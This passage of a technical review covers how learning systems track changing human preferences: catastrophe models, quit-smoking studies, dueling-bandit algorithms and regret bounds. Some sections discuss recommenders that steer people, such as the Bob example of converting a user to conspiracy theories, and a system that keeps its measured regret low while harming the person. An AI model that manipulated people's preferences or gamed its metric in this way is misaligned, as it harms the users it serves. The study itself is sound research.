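The cusp does not fully support the switching model, though, because the attitude also drifts before it jumps. As a rises from −0.50 to 0.385, the attitude moves gradually from −1.19 to −0.58. The jump accounts for nearly three-quarters of the movement from opposition to support, and gradual change accounts for the rest.

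### Does the cusp fit real attitudes?

*Sudden transitions in attitudes* (2003), by van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt, tested the idea on large surveys of political attitudes. In their model, attitude changes depend on information and on the person's involvement in the issue. People with little involvement should adjust smoothly, while highly involved people should resist for a long time and then switch. They concluded that the data supported the model, but warned that involvement might be correlated with the attitude itself and called for better measures.

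Grasman and colleagues refitted the model to some of the same data. The 1,387 Dutch respondents had answered, on a five-point scale, whether the government should force companies to share profits with workers as generously as with shareholders. The best version of the model set *a* from a person's left–right orientation and political involvement, and *b* from involvement alone.

The cusp model had a BIC of 3,660, compared with 3,986 for a logistic curve and 4,019 for a straight line. The BIC measures fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better, so the cusp model clearly did best. The logistic curve can be as steep as the data require, but it never has two resting points.

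Other results were less favourable. Only 52 respondents, or about 4%, fell in the region where the model predicts two resting points. An older guideline sets the minimum at 10%, but Grasman and colleagues call that figure somewhat arbitrary and prefer the comparison with the logistic curve. The cusp also scored worse on explained variance, at −0.10 compared with 0.16 for the logistic curve. Some researchers recommend rejecting the model in such cases. Grasman and colleagues reply that this measure is unsuitable for the skewed distributions the cusp produces.

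The main limitation is that each person answered only once, so the survey can't show anyone switching views. It can show that people with similar orientation and involvement hold opposing views, but this could also happen in a population split into two camps where nobody ever changes sides.

Critics have also objected that social scientists choose the factors behind a and b ad hoc. According to *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015), the use of cusp models has been limited because they are hard to fit and to compare with alternatives. In a talk, *Cascading transitions in psych-social systems*, van der Maas gave quitting smoking, radicalisation and dropping out of school as examples of tipping points, but said the field still lacks mathematical models that explain them.

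### Sudden decisions to stop smoking

Research on smoking follows a choice that individuals reversed. West and Sohal (2006), in *"Catastrophic" pathways to smoking cessation*, surveyed 918 smokers in England who had tried to quit and 996 ex-smokers. Of the smokers, 48.6% had begun their latest attempt as soon as they decided to stop. Unplanned attempts also seemed to work better, with 2.6 times the odds of lasting at least six months. Drawing on catastrophe theory, West and Sohal proposed that "tension" about smoking builds up until a "trigger", which may be small, switches the person's motivation. They suggested that quitting immediately can signal a more complete change than planning to quit later.

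Unplanned attempts are still common. In *Quit attempts and cessation support among people who smoke cigarettes non-daily*, Jackson, Cox and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys of smokers in Great Britain from 2020 to 2026. Among those who had tried to quit in the past year, 56% of daily smokers and 59% of occasional smokers had not planned their latest attempt. In Norway, *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021* reports corresponding figures of 31% and 51%.

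The evidence that unplanned attempts succeed more often is weaker, partly because it relies on smokers' memories. Perski, West and Brown (2022), in *Estimated Failure to Report Unsuccessful Quit Attempts by Type of Cessation Aid*, estimated that after three months, smokers fail to report 97% of unaided attempts that lasted less than a day and 80% of those that lasted between a day and a week. They did not separate planned from unplanned attempts, but if people are especially likely to forget unplanned attempts that failed, surveys will exaggerate how often unplanned attempts succeed.

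The success of spontaneous quit attempts may also have a simpler explanation than a complete change of motivation. Garnett, Shahab and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Association Between Spontaneous Quit Attempts and Improved Smoking Cessation Success*, followed up 2,018 smokers in England after six months and concluded that spontaneous attempts do better apparently because people who make them are less likely to cut down first. The Norwegian paper, citing other research, describes spontaneous and planned attempts as about equally successful.

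The figures from Jackson and colleagues don't suggest that unplanned attempts have an advantage either. Everyone in the initial survey still smoked, so it covered only failed attempts, while the follow-up a year later included successful ones. Unplanned attempts made up 56% to 59% of attempts in the initial survey and 46% to 50% in the follow-up. If they succeeded more often, their share should have been smaller in the initial survey. This is only a rough check, because 14% of the smokers took part in the follow-up, and they were older on average.

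A sudden act can also follow a gradual change of mind. *I did not intend to stop. I just could not stand cigarettes*, an interview study of older people, found that some had quit almost on impulse, but it leaves open whether a longer, unspoken decision came first. In *Measured, opportunistic, unexpected and naïve quitting*, Smith, Carter and colleagues (2017) interviewed 37 Australian ex-smokers and distinguished the kinds of quitting named in their title. A system that tracks only cigarette purchases would record an abrupt change whether the change of mind was sudden or gradual. If it also asked people how much they wanted to smoke, it might detect a gradual change.

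Many switches also reverse. At Jackson and colleagues' follow-up, only 29% of the daily smokers who had tried to quit in the past year were still not smoking. For most of the others, evidence from before the attempt had become accurate again. A system that deleted this evidence on the day they quit would have had to relearn their old habits, so setting old evidence aside would be safer than deleting it.

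### When only part of a preference changes

A switch rarely changes everything a person wants. Suppose a system uses Bradley–Terry scores for ten options, and the person suddenly stops liking one of them. Only 9 of the 45 pairs include that option. The old answers about the other 36 are still valid, but a full restart would discard them. Restarting can also discard valid answers when data are pooled across users, because an event that changes one user's tastes may not change anyone else's.

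Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed PEARL, published in November 2026, to forget selectively. In their main test, PEARL chooses one of four replies for a user and receives a rating between 0 and 1. A small neural network converts the user and each reply into 128 numbers, called features, and uses them to predict the reply's rating. PEARL also records how much it has learned about different combinations of features, and uses this to calculate an uncertainty, σ, for each prediction.

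PEARL tracks its recent errors for each user separately. After every rating, it updates the running average

new ε = 0.3 · ε + 0.7 · |rating − prediction|.

It then picks the reply with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 · ε · σ.

When PEARL predicts a user's ratings well, ε is small and PEARL picks the reply with the highest predicted rating. ε rises when the ratings differ from its predictions, which leads PEARL to try replies whose predicted ratings are less certain. For example, if ε is 0.10 and a reply with a predicted rating of 0.8 receives 0.2, ε rises to 0.45.

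The second mechanism controls what PEARL forgets. In ordinary methods of this type, each rating permanently reduces the uncertainty about similar replies. When PEARL makes an error larger than the user's running average, it raises that uncertainty again in proportion to the square of the error, but never above its starting level. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who changes their mind about how wordy replies should be, but not about how formal. PEARL should then try replies of different lengths while keeping what it has learned about formality.

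They calculate a detection delay of a single interaction, but this only means that one rating moves ε more than halfway to its new level. A careless click has the same effect, so PEARL cannot at first distinguish it from a real change in the user. PEARL does recover quickly from a false alarm. In the example above, two further predictions that miss by only 0.1 would bring ε back down to about 0.13.

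Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove an upper limit on regret in which the term for adapting grows with the number of users who change, not with the total number of users. However, when they apply the limit to their own experiment, this term comes to about 161,000. Regret there could not exceed about 50,000 anyway, because the experiment has about 50,000 interactions with ratings between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this scale.

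The experiment used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of replies from language models. After training the network on half of each user's data, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted some users' ratings, so their favourite replies became their least favourite. The table shows average ratings after ten passes through the remaining data. The greedy method keeps learning but always picks the reply with the highest predicted rating.

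| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without selective forgetting | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | not reported | 0.684 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

PEARL lost almost nothing when preferences were stable, and selective forgetting added about 2.5 points when at least half the users changed. Trying alternatives mattered more in a smaller simulation with ten fixed options, where every user's tastes reversed. The greedy method kept offering the old favourites and scored 0.711, compared with 0.776 for random selection and 0.848 for PEARL.

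Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested less selective ways to forget on PRISM, with half the users inverted. The best was a restart that reset all uncertainty whenever the average error across users passed a threshold. It scored 0.621, two points below PEARL. Discounting scored 0.614 and a sliding window 0.560, though the window was at a disadvantage because even the longest tested held only 1,000 interactions from a pool of about 1,500 users. A version of PEARL that raised uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637, which suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing where to forget and little from waiting for a large error.

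PEARL's advantage took time to appear. After one pass through the data, it led the greedy method only when three-quarters of the users had changed, by 4.7 points. It was level when half had changed and 1.3 points behind when a quarter had. Later passes reused the same interactions, which a deployed system could not do with live users. The results for unchanged users are also inconsistent. One comparison shows almost no difference between the methods, while another shows higher average regret for these users with PEARL (0.240) than with the greedy method (0.190).

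PRISM contains real ratings, but Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy imposed the changes themselves, so the results do not show how often people switch or how much of a preference changes when they do. The results also do not test the example of length and formality, because all of an affected user's ratings reversed at once. Someone who had rated accurate replies highly now rated them low, while other users' ratings did not change.

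Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that preferences go stale only in part. Their evidence is that errors after the reversal were largest for users who had said they cared most about helpfulness, fluency or factual accuracy. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.18. The reversal also affected every aspect of these users' ratings, so the pattern can only show which preferences the network had learned best beforehand.

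## The case for assuming nothing about the path of change

The evidence for both slow drift and sudden switches is thin. The tests of learning methods used simulated changes, and none of the work on either model predicted when a given person's tastes would change or by how much. The adversarial model suits a designer who doesn't trust such predictions.

Another reason for caution is that other people have an interest in changing users' preferences. Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, point to ample evidence that recommendations change what users prefer. Someone who uses one recommender also uses others and sees advertisements. An advertiser can launch a campaign of any size on any day, so assuming a limit on how far preferences move partly means assuming a limit on the advertiser's budget. A competitor who notices that a system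 has settled on A may choose that moment to promote B.

The guarantees for drift and switching hold only if the designer's limit on change is right. If preferences move more than V or jump more than S times, the guarantee no longer holds, and this may not be visible in the system's records. A guarantee that covers every path cannot fail in this way because it doesn't depend on such a limit.

### Two learners that play each other

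Saha and Gupta's algorithm for this model is DEX3.P, the simpler method from which they built DEX3.S. It too runs two copies of Exp3 against each other. All weights W(k) start at 1, and each copy proposes option k with probability

p(k) = (1 − ρ) · W(k)/Σⱼ W(j) + ρ/K,

where ρ is the share of random proposals. The reward r is 1 for the copy whose option the person picks and 0 for the other. Each copy then credits the option it proposed with

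g(k) = (r + β)/p(k),

and every other option with β/p(k). Finally, it multiplies each weight by e^(η · g(k)), as in DEX3.S but without the extra share of weight.

Dividing by p(k) corrects for how rarely a copy proposes an option. An option with a probability of one in ten gets ten times the credit when it wins, so over many rounds its credit roughly matches what it would have received if the copy had proposed it every time. The small bonus β favours options that the copy rarely tries. Saha and Gupta need it for a guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average.

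With two options and 10,000 rounds, the settings are η ≈ 0.003, β ≈ 0.006 and ρ ≈ 0.012, so a single careless click has little effect. Suppose one copy proposes A in the first round, the other proposes B, and the person picks A. The winning copy credits A with about 2, which raises A's weight by 0.6%. The losing copy gives both options the same tiny credit, so their relative weights there don't change.

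The proof rests on a short piece of algebra. Let x and y be the options that the two copies propose, and let j be any fixed option. By not proposing j, the first copy loses P(j, y) − P(x, y) and the second loses P(j, x) − P(y, x). Since P(x, y) and P(y, x) add up to 1, the average of the two losses is

½ · (P(j, x) + P(j, y) − 1),

which is the charge per round in the definition of static regret. If neither copy does much worse than the best fixed option, the whole system doesn't either. Exp3 meets that condition for any sequence of rewards, including rewards that an opponent sets after watching its earlier choices. For each copy, the person and the other copy together fill the opponent's role.

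The result is a static regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the regret is about 141, or 0.014 per round, and over a million rounds the average falls to 0.0014. The random choices are essential because if the system's offers were predictable, some path of preferences would make them wrong again and again.

### Why the target has to change too

Saha and Gupta call competing with a fixed option "an interesting but modest goal". No algorithm can achieve the more ambitious goal of low dynamic regret on every path of change.

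To see why, suppose a coin toss before each round decides whether the person picks A over B with probability 0.65 or 0.35, so past answers don't help predict the next one. A system that offers one option alone is wrong half the time and loses 0.15 each time it is wrong. A system that offers both loses 0.075 every round. Either way, expected dynamic regret grows in proportion to T, reaching 750 after 10,000 rounds and 75,000 after a million. The static regret of a system that always offers both would average only about 6 after 10,000 rounds, because neither A nor B is noticeably better over the whole period.

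A designer who adopts the adversarial model doesn't have to assume anything about how preferences change, but accepts a weaker target. The √(KT) rate for DEX3.P bounds a different quantity than the rates for drift and switching do.

### The best fixed option for someone who has changed

Suppose a person eats meat for six years and then becomes vegetarian, with equally strong preferences before and after. After ten years, the best fixed option in hindsight is still meat, by six years to four, so a system that recommended meat throughout would have no static regret. Vegetables become the best fixed option only after the twelfth year, six years after the person changed.

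With three options, the best fixed option may be one that was never the person's favourite. Suppose preferences change halfway through as follows.

| Choice probability | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat over vegetables | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fish over vegetables | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fish over meat | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Fish beats both meat and vegetables on average, although the person likes meat best in the first half and vegetables best in the second. Saha and Gupta note that their guarantee also holds against the von Neumann winner of the averaged probabilities, a mix of options that no single option beats more than half the time. Here the mix is fish alone. DEX3.P will do nearly as well as a system that always serves fish, but the person never holds the averaged preferences at any point.

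Over 10,000 rounds, a system that offers only fish has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 1,000. A system that offers only meat has a static regret of 1,000 and a dynamic regret of 2,000. Static regret does show that meat is the worse choice, and fish would be sensible for a caterer who had to sign one contract for the whole period. But a recommender can change its offer at any time, so the best fixed choice is a weak standard to judge it against.

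Static regret is still useful for comparing two systems that serve the same person. With two options, dynamic regret exceeds static regret by the same amount whatever the system offers (1.5 in every row of the earlier ten-round table), so both measures rank systems in the same order. But a low static regret doesn't prove good service, and static regret is unreliable for comparing people whose preferences change in different ways.

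An experiment in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the second problem, though with prediction models rather than people. A learner had to weight five models as their quality changed. In one test, Wang measured the learner's regret against the best fixed weights. In a separate test, Wang counted the events that a combination of models failed to flag.

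| Pattern of change | Regret against the best fixed weights, divided by √T | Events missed with fixed weights | Events missed with adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.022 | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| Gradual | 0.012 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Recurring | 0.007 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The regret figures are for 1,000 rounds and the slowest of three learning rates, which did best. Recurring change was the easiest pattern by this measure. Wang explains that the swings average out, which makes fixed weights competitive and reduces the apparent regret. In the other test, however, fixed weights missed the most events under recurring change, and adaptive weights cut the misses by about a fifth. The tests had different set-ups, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the patterns ranked differently in each. Similarly, if a person's tastes swing with the seasons, a system could get an excellent static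 score while recommending the wrong thing for half the year.

### A limited number of false answers

Some outside influences are brief, such as when a child borrows the account or someone pays for fake clicks. A model between fixed and adversarial preferences covers these cases by keeping the person's preferences constant but letting an opponent falsify up to C of the answers. Researchers call this falsification corruption.

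Someone who picks A with a constant probability of 0.65 will pick it about 6,500 times in 10,000 comparisons. An opponent would have to change about 1,500 of those answers to B to make the options look equal. If the learner settles on an option after the first 100 comparisons, 15 false answers are enough. A learner can therefore tolerate many false answers if it doesn't settle on an option too early.

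The corruption model fits lasting change poorly. If the person in the running example switches after round 5,000, the whole second half counts as corrupted, which makes C so large that a guarantee is worth little.

### When the person reacts to the system

In every example so far, the person's preferences would have followed the same path whatever the system did. Because the adversarial model allows any path, it also formally covers preferences that the system itself shapes. Exp3's limit on regret still holds for these preferences, but the regret no longer measures what a designer cares about.

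Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explained the problem and proposed an alternative. They worked with systems that offer one option per round. Let uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the person's enjoyment in round t, between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything the system has offered so far. Ordinary regret is

max over y of Σₜ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σₜ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

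The first term replaces the current offer with y but keeps the history. It describes an impossible situation in which the person reacts to the system's real offers while secretly receiving y all along. Policy regret lets the person react to y from the start:

max over y of Σₜ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σₜ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

If the person doesn't react to the system, policy regret and ordinary regret are equal. If the person does react, ordinary regret "does not admit any natural interpretation", according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

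Policy regret compares performance with that of a single option repeated forever. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter version, complete policy regret, which compares performance with that of the best possible sequence of offers.

Two imaginary people show how the measures differ. The first tires of whatever the system has just shown. Either option is worth 0.8 to them, but only 0.4 if the system also offered it in the previous round. The second can acquire a taste for B. A is always worth 0.6 to them. B is worth 0.3 until they have had it 20 times in a row, and then 0.9 for as long as the run continues. The table gives totals for 1,000 rounds, ignoring the first person's first round.

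| Person | What the system offers | Enjoyment | Ordinary regret | Policy regret | Complete policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tires of repeats | A every time | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Tires of repeats | A and B in turn | 800 | −200 | −400 | 0 |
| Can acquire a taste | A every time | 600 | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| Can acquire a taste | B every time | 888 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first person, ordinary regret is misleading. It is 400 for the system that repeats A, because B would have been fresh in every round. But a system that switched to B for good would soon bore the person just as much. Policy regret accounts for this boredom, but it is zero for the repetitive system, because always repeating B is no better than always repeating A. Only complete policy regret reflects the fact that variety would have doubled the person's enjoyment.

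Ordinary regret does not capture the second person's loss. As long as the system offers A, one serving of B would be worth only 0.3, so A looks like the better choice in every round. A system that gives up on B after ten tries draws the wrong conclusion from accurate data. Offering both options side by side may not help, since the person would usually pick A and never get used to B.

A system can even keep its ordinary regret low by doing harm. Arora and colleagues describe an option that makes every option equally bad in the next round. If the system always chooses it, the person enjoys almost nothing, but ordinary regret barely rises because, from the second round on, no other option would have been better in that round.

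### What limited memory makes provable

Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the person enjoys nothing in the remaining rounds if the system's first offer is the wrong one, and enjoys everything fully otherwise. The system has no information when it makes that offer, so with two options there is always a person for whom it chooses wrongly at least half the time. Its expected policy regret over T rounds is then about T/2 or more, while its ordinary regret is zero. Someone who abandons an app after one offensive recommendation behaves much like the person in the proof.

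The system can do better if the person has a limited memory, so that enjoyment depends only on the current offer and the m offers before it. Arora and colleagues adapt any ordinary learning algorithm to this setting by grouping rounds into batches. The system repeats one option for τ rounds, then gives the algorithm the average enjoyment as if it were the result of a single round.

The regret has two parts. The learner's ordinary regret over T/τ batches is about √(KT/τ), and multiplying by the τ rounds in each batch gives about √(KTτ). The person is also still reacting to the previous option during the first m rounds of each batch, which adds at most mT/τ in total. With τ of order T^(1/3), both parts are of order T^(2/3).

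Batches do reveal the acquired taste. In a batch of 200 rounds, B is worth 0.3 for 20 rounds and 0.9 for the other 180, an average of 0.84, so it clearly beats A. With m = 20 and T = 10,000, the best batch length is also about 200 rounds, and the limit on policy regret is roughly 3,000, ignoring constants. That is no better than never discovering B, which also gives a regret of about 3,000. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 65,000, compared with a regret of 300,000 for never discovering B.

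Showing one option 200 times in a row is about the worst way to treat the person who tires of repeats. The guarantee still holds, because it is relative only to other systems that repeat options.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can improve on this T^(2/3) rate against opponents with limited memory, except by logarithmic factors. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), such opponents can force regret of this order even if the system learns after each round what every option would have been worth.

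The simplest case is a person who dislikes change and loses a fixed amount whenever the system switches options. In November 2026, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, determined the exact rate for this case up to a constant:

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K),

or T if that is smaller. Plain batches miss this rate by the logarithmic factor because they waste information. Gan's learner switches up to four times within each block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to results just before and after a switch. Anything that affects all options alike, such as a person's mood, has little time to change between those moments, so it largely cancels out.

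Designers can do far better if they know how people react. Malik and colleagues consider a memory in which recent offers count for more than older ones. In general, a person may react differently to every pattern of recent offers, so with a memory of length m, regret can keep growing in proportion to T until T reaches about 2^m, which is about a million rounds for m = 20. Malik and colleagues therefore assume "repeated exposure optimality", meaning that some option, once the person has had it m times in a row, beats every other sequence of offers.

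Their algorithm shows each remaining option for a while without recording anything, then shows it again as many times and records the results, and finally drops the options that are clearly worse. Its complete policy regret is about

√(KT) + (m + M) · K,

where M is the designer's upper limit on the length of the person's memory. For the acquired taste, with M = 50 and T = 10,000, this comes to about 280, less than a tenth of the figure for batches. Malik and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do without some such M. The designer has to know in advance how long a taste could take to develop.

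Malik and colleagues support the assumption with evidence about skill rather than taste. Professional darts players throw their first dart less accurately than later ones, and basketball players improve over their first few free throws. The researchers suggest that the assumption may also suit recommender systems, but it is false for anyone who tires of repetition.

### Models of boredom and habit

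Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, make the opposite assumption. Each option has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. After every round it becomes

c · (s + 1) if the system showed the option, and c · s if it did not,

plus some random noise. The constant c, between 0 and 1, determines how long satiation lasts. Enjoyment is b − λs, where b is the option's value when fresh and λ is the person's sensitivity to repetition.

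With b = 0.8, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, if the system shows an option repeatedly, the option's value falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, and approaches 0.4. After a long run of repeats, resting the option for one round restores its value to 0.6, and resting it for two rounds restores it to 0.7.

If all options have the same constants, a greedy system, which always picks the option that is most enjoyable at the time, is optimal and rotates through them. Otherwise, skipping a favourite for a round may increase total enjoyment. Suppose three rounds are left, B is worth 1.75 when fresh and A is worth 1, and both have c = 0.5 and λ = 1. A greedy system shows B twice, for 1.75 and 1.25. B and A are then both worth 1, so the total is 4. Showing B, A and B instead yields 1.75, 1 and 1.5, for a total of 4.25.

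When the constants are unknown, Liu and colleagues' method shows each option many times in a row, estimates its constants from the decline in enjoyment, and then plans w rounds ahead. Its regret is of order √K · T^(2/3) · log T, but this is measured against a lenient benchmark. At the start of each stretch of w rounds, the ideal plan starts with whatever boredom the system has already caused, so the regret doesn't count the long-term effects of earlier offers. Short plans seem to be enough in practice. In a simulation with five options, computing the best plan for 30 rounds took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 rounds at a time took less than two seconds and gave similar enjoyment.

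Liu and colleagues describe satiation as just one plausible way people react, and mention another, brand loyalty, where enjoyment grows with use. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) allows for both by assuming that an option's value rises with exposure, at a diminishing rate, and then falls after a tipping point. A song that grows on people before they get sick of it fits this description.

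Researchers call an option restless if its value changes regardless of what the system does, and rested if its value changes only when the system shows it (*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, 2022). Real tastes may change in both ways, as when a joke goes out of fashion and also gets less funny with repetition. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) studies values that fall in both ways and proves that always choosing the currently best option can be a mistake, even for a system that knows every value exactly.

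Preferences can also reinforce themselves. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a person who picks one item from a menu of k. The probability of picking each item is proportional to its score, which depends on the person's past choices. For example, if an item's score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of past choices, someone who has chosen A and B equally often is equally likely to pick either, but someone who has chosen A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time picks A over B with probability 77%.

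Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how the person reacts. In their counterexample, the system can get the best later results only by making an early commitment that it cannot reverse. They therefore measure regret against a narrower set, the mixes of items that some choice of menus could produce whatever the person's history. They achieve regret of order T^(3/4) against this set, provided every item always has some chance of being selected and the person's reactions follow a fairly simple formula. The set contains roughly all the mixes that are diverse enough. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for diverse recommendations, because a system that avoids content "rabbit holes" doesn't have to lead people back out of them.

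In their later work, the person's memory fades. If memory fades slowly but is still short compared with the whole period, and liking grows with familiarity, a system can compete with nearly any mix of items. If memory fades within a fixed number of rounds and reactions are less regular, competing with even the narrower reference may be impractical when there are many items.

### Whose enjoyment counts

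The reward in both of Agarwal and Brown's models goes to the platform and may be advertising revenue, so a system could achieve low regret by steering people towards whatever is profitable. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) makes such steering the explicit goal. It represents a population as balls of different types in an urn, and its regret measures how far the system falls short of the best possible increase in one type.

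Even if the reward is the person's own enjoyment, policy regret can favour manipulation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. If we add up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third round, and a system that leaves him alone has a large policy regret.

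Bob's case has the same mathematical form as the acquired taste. In both, a person dislikes something at first and rates it highly after exposure. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with identical numbers can make the same influence seem desirable, so one can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is. The designer has to decide whether to judge the influence by the person's earlier or later preferences.

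They compare eight ways of deciding and find serious flaws in all of them. If only the final self counts, the system may influence people however it likes, as long as they approve afterwards. If only the initial self counts, people can never change their minds and may end up unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial self would push him into poetry and keep him there.

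The most cautious of the eight approaches permits a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The rule also prevents the person who could acquire a taste for B from ever acquiring it, if inaction means carrying on with A, because their present self values A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

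## How far the choice of model changes the guarantee

Each of the three models comes with a bound, a proven upper limit on regret. To see how much the bound depends on the model, we can apply the bounds to four imaginary people who each choose between A and B for 10,000 rounds.

- One jump: the person picks A with probability 0.65 for 5,000 rounds and 0.35 from then on.
- Even drift: the probability slides from 0.65 to 0.35 in equal steps.
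- Alternation: the probability jumps between 0.65 and 0.35 a hundred times, about once every 99 rounds.
- Near-tie: the person is almost indifferent, with a probability of 0.5005 in odd rounds and 0.4995 in even ones.

### Three bounds for four people

The switching bound is √((S + 1)KT), and the slow-drift model's variation bound is (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). V is 0.30 for the jump and the drift, 30 for the alternation and about 10 for the near-tie. The adversarial model bounds only static regret, at about √(KT), or 141. With two options, however, dynamic regret equals static regret plus the best fixed option's own dynamic regret, so we can bound dynamic regret by adding that amount to the static bound.

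The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the regret of a system that shows both options in every round and learns nothing.

| Person | Switching bound | Variation bound | Static bound plus loss of best fixed option | Learning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 200 | 391 | 141 + 750 = 891 | 750 |
| Even drift | 14,142 | 391 | 141 + 375 = 516 | 375 |
| Alternation | 1,421 | 1,817 | 141 + 743 = 884 | 750 |
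| Near-tie | 14,142 | 1,260 | 141 + 2.5 = 144 | 2.5 |

The switching model gives the lowest bound for the person whose preferences jump, and the slow-drift model gives the lowest for the person whose preferences drift evenly. The adversarial model gives the lowest bound for the other two people, although its assumptions are the weakest. Choosing the wrong model can make the bound much higher, as with the even drift, where the switching model's bound is 36 times the slow-drift model's.

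Only two of the twelve bounds are lower than the regret of learning nothing, and both are for the single jump. Ten thousand rounds is short for theorems of this kind. If the same jump happens halfway through a million rounds, the switching bound is 2,000 and the variation bound is about 8,400, compared with 75,000 for learning nothing. For a drift spread over a million rounds, the variation bound is again about 8,400, compared with 37,500 for learning nothing. Few people will answer a million questions from one system, so the bounds are more informative about systems that pool many users' answers.

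### Counting changes of the best option

The switching bound for the even drift is high because S counts all 9,999 tiny steps. But a system has to change its offer only once, when the best option changes from A to B halfway through. Kleine Buening and Saha proved a bound that counts only changes of the best option. If S counts only that one change, √((S + 1)KT) falls from 14,142 to 200, the same as for the single jump.

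The difference can be just as large with three options. In one of Kleine Buening and Saha's examples, the person picks option 1 over either of the others with probability 0.55 in every round. Option 2 always beats option 3 in odd rounds and always loses to it in even ones. These reversals make S and V both about T, but option 1 is always best, and a system that has found it can ignore the rest. Kleine Buening and Saha also define a narrower version of V, which is zero in this example because it counts only changes in how often the current best option wins.

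In the near-tie, the best option changes in every round, so counting those changes doesn't help. A system that ignored them all would lose only 2.5.

### When change never stops

If a person keeps drifting at a constant pace, V and S grow in proportion to T, so every bound on dynamic regret stops improving, as the variation bound did in the case for slow drift.

Suppose preferences drift by δ per round, so that V = δT. The variation bound becomes

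(KδT)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) = (Kδ)^(1/3) · T.

If preferences instead jump once every n rounds, there are T/n constant stretches, and the switching bound becomes

√(K · (T/n) · T) = √(K/n) · T.

Assuming smooth drift doesn't help either. The smooth-drift bound is proportional to T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) · λ^(1/(2β+1)), where λ describes the path after rescaling time to run from 0 to 1. If the person keeps changing at the same pace, a longer record fits more change into that interval, so λ grows like T^β and the bound grows linearly with T.

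The average regret per round therefore settles at a level set by the pace of change. For someone who drifts back and forth at 0.00003 a round, the earlier bound of 0.039 is slightly more than the 0.0375 that a system would lose by learning nothing. At a tenth of that pace the bound is 0.018, so learning is worthwhile. The bound halves if drift is eight times slower, or if jumps are four times rarer.

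According to Suk, earlier work proved that a rate of δ^(1/3) · T is the best possible for systems that receive rewards. A better algorithm therefore can't solve the problem, though recording more about the situation, such as the time of day, might reduce it.

### When the designer doesn't know how much change to expect

The switching and variation bounds in the first table assume that the designer knows S or V in advance and sets the learning speed to match. For DEX3.S, Saha and Gupta set it to √(S/(KT)), where S is the number of constant stretches. The alternation has 101 stretches, so its learning speed is 0.071. A designer who doesn't know S can use 1/√(KT), which is 0.007 here. That is ten times too slow for this person and gives the weaker bound of S√(KT), about 14,300 instead of 1,421.

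For the slow-drift model, the window argument shows what a wrong guess costs. If the designer chooses the window for a budget of V₀ but the true budget is V, the losses from noise and staleness add up to

(KV₀)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · (1 + V/V₀).

If the guessed budget is ten times too low, this total is 2.6 times what it would have been with the right budget, compared with 1.2 times if the guess is ten times too high. A guess 100 times too low makes the total 11 times as large, and one 100 times too high makes it 2.3 times as large. A designer in doubt should therefore assume more change.

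Newer algorithms don't need a guess at the number of changes. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) traces their development for systems that receive rewards. AdSwitch was the first to come close to the best possible regret without knowing the number of changes. MASTER runs a standard algorithm at several time scales and restarts when it detects a change. The paper's own bound depends only on how many times the best option changes, and its algorithm doesn't need to know that number in advance.

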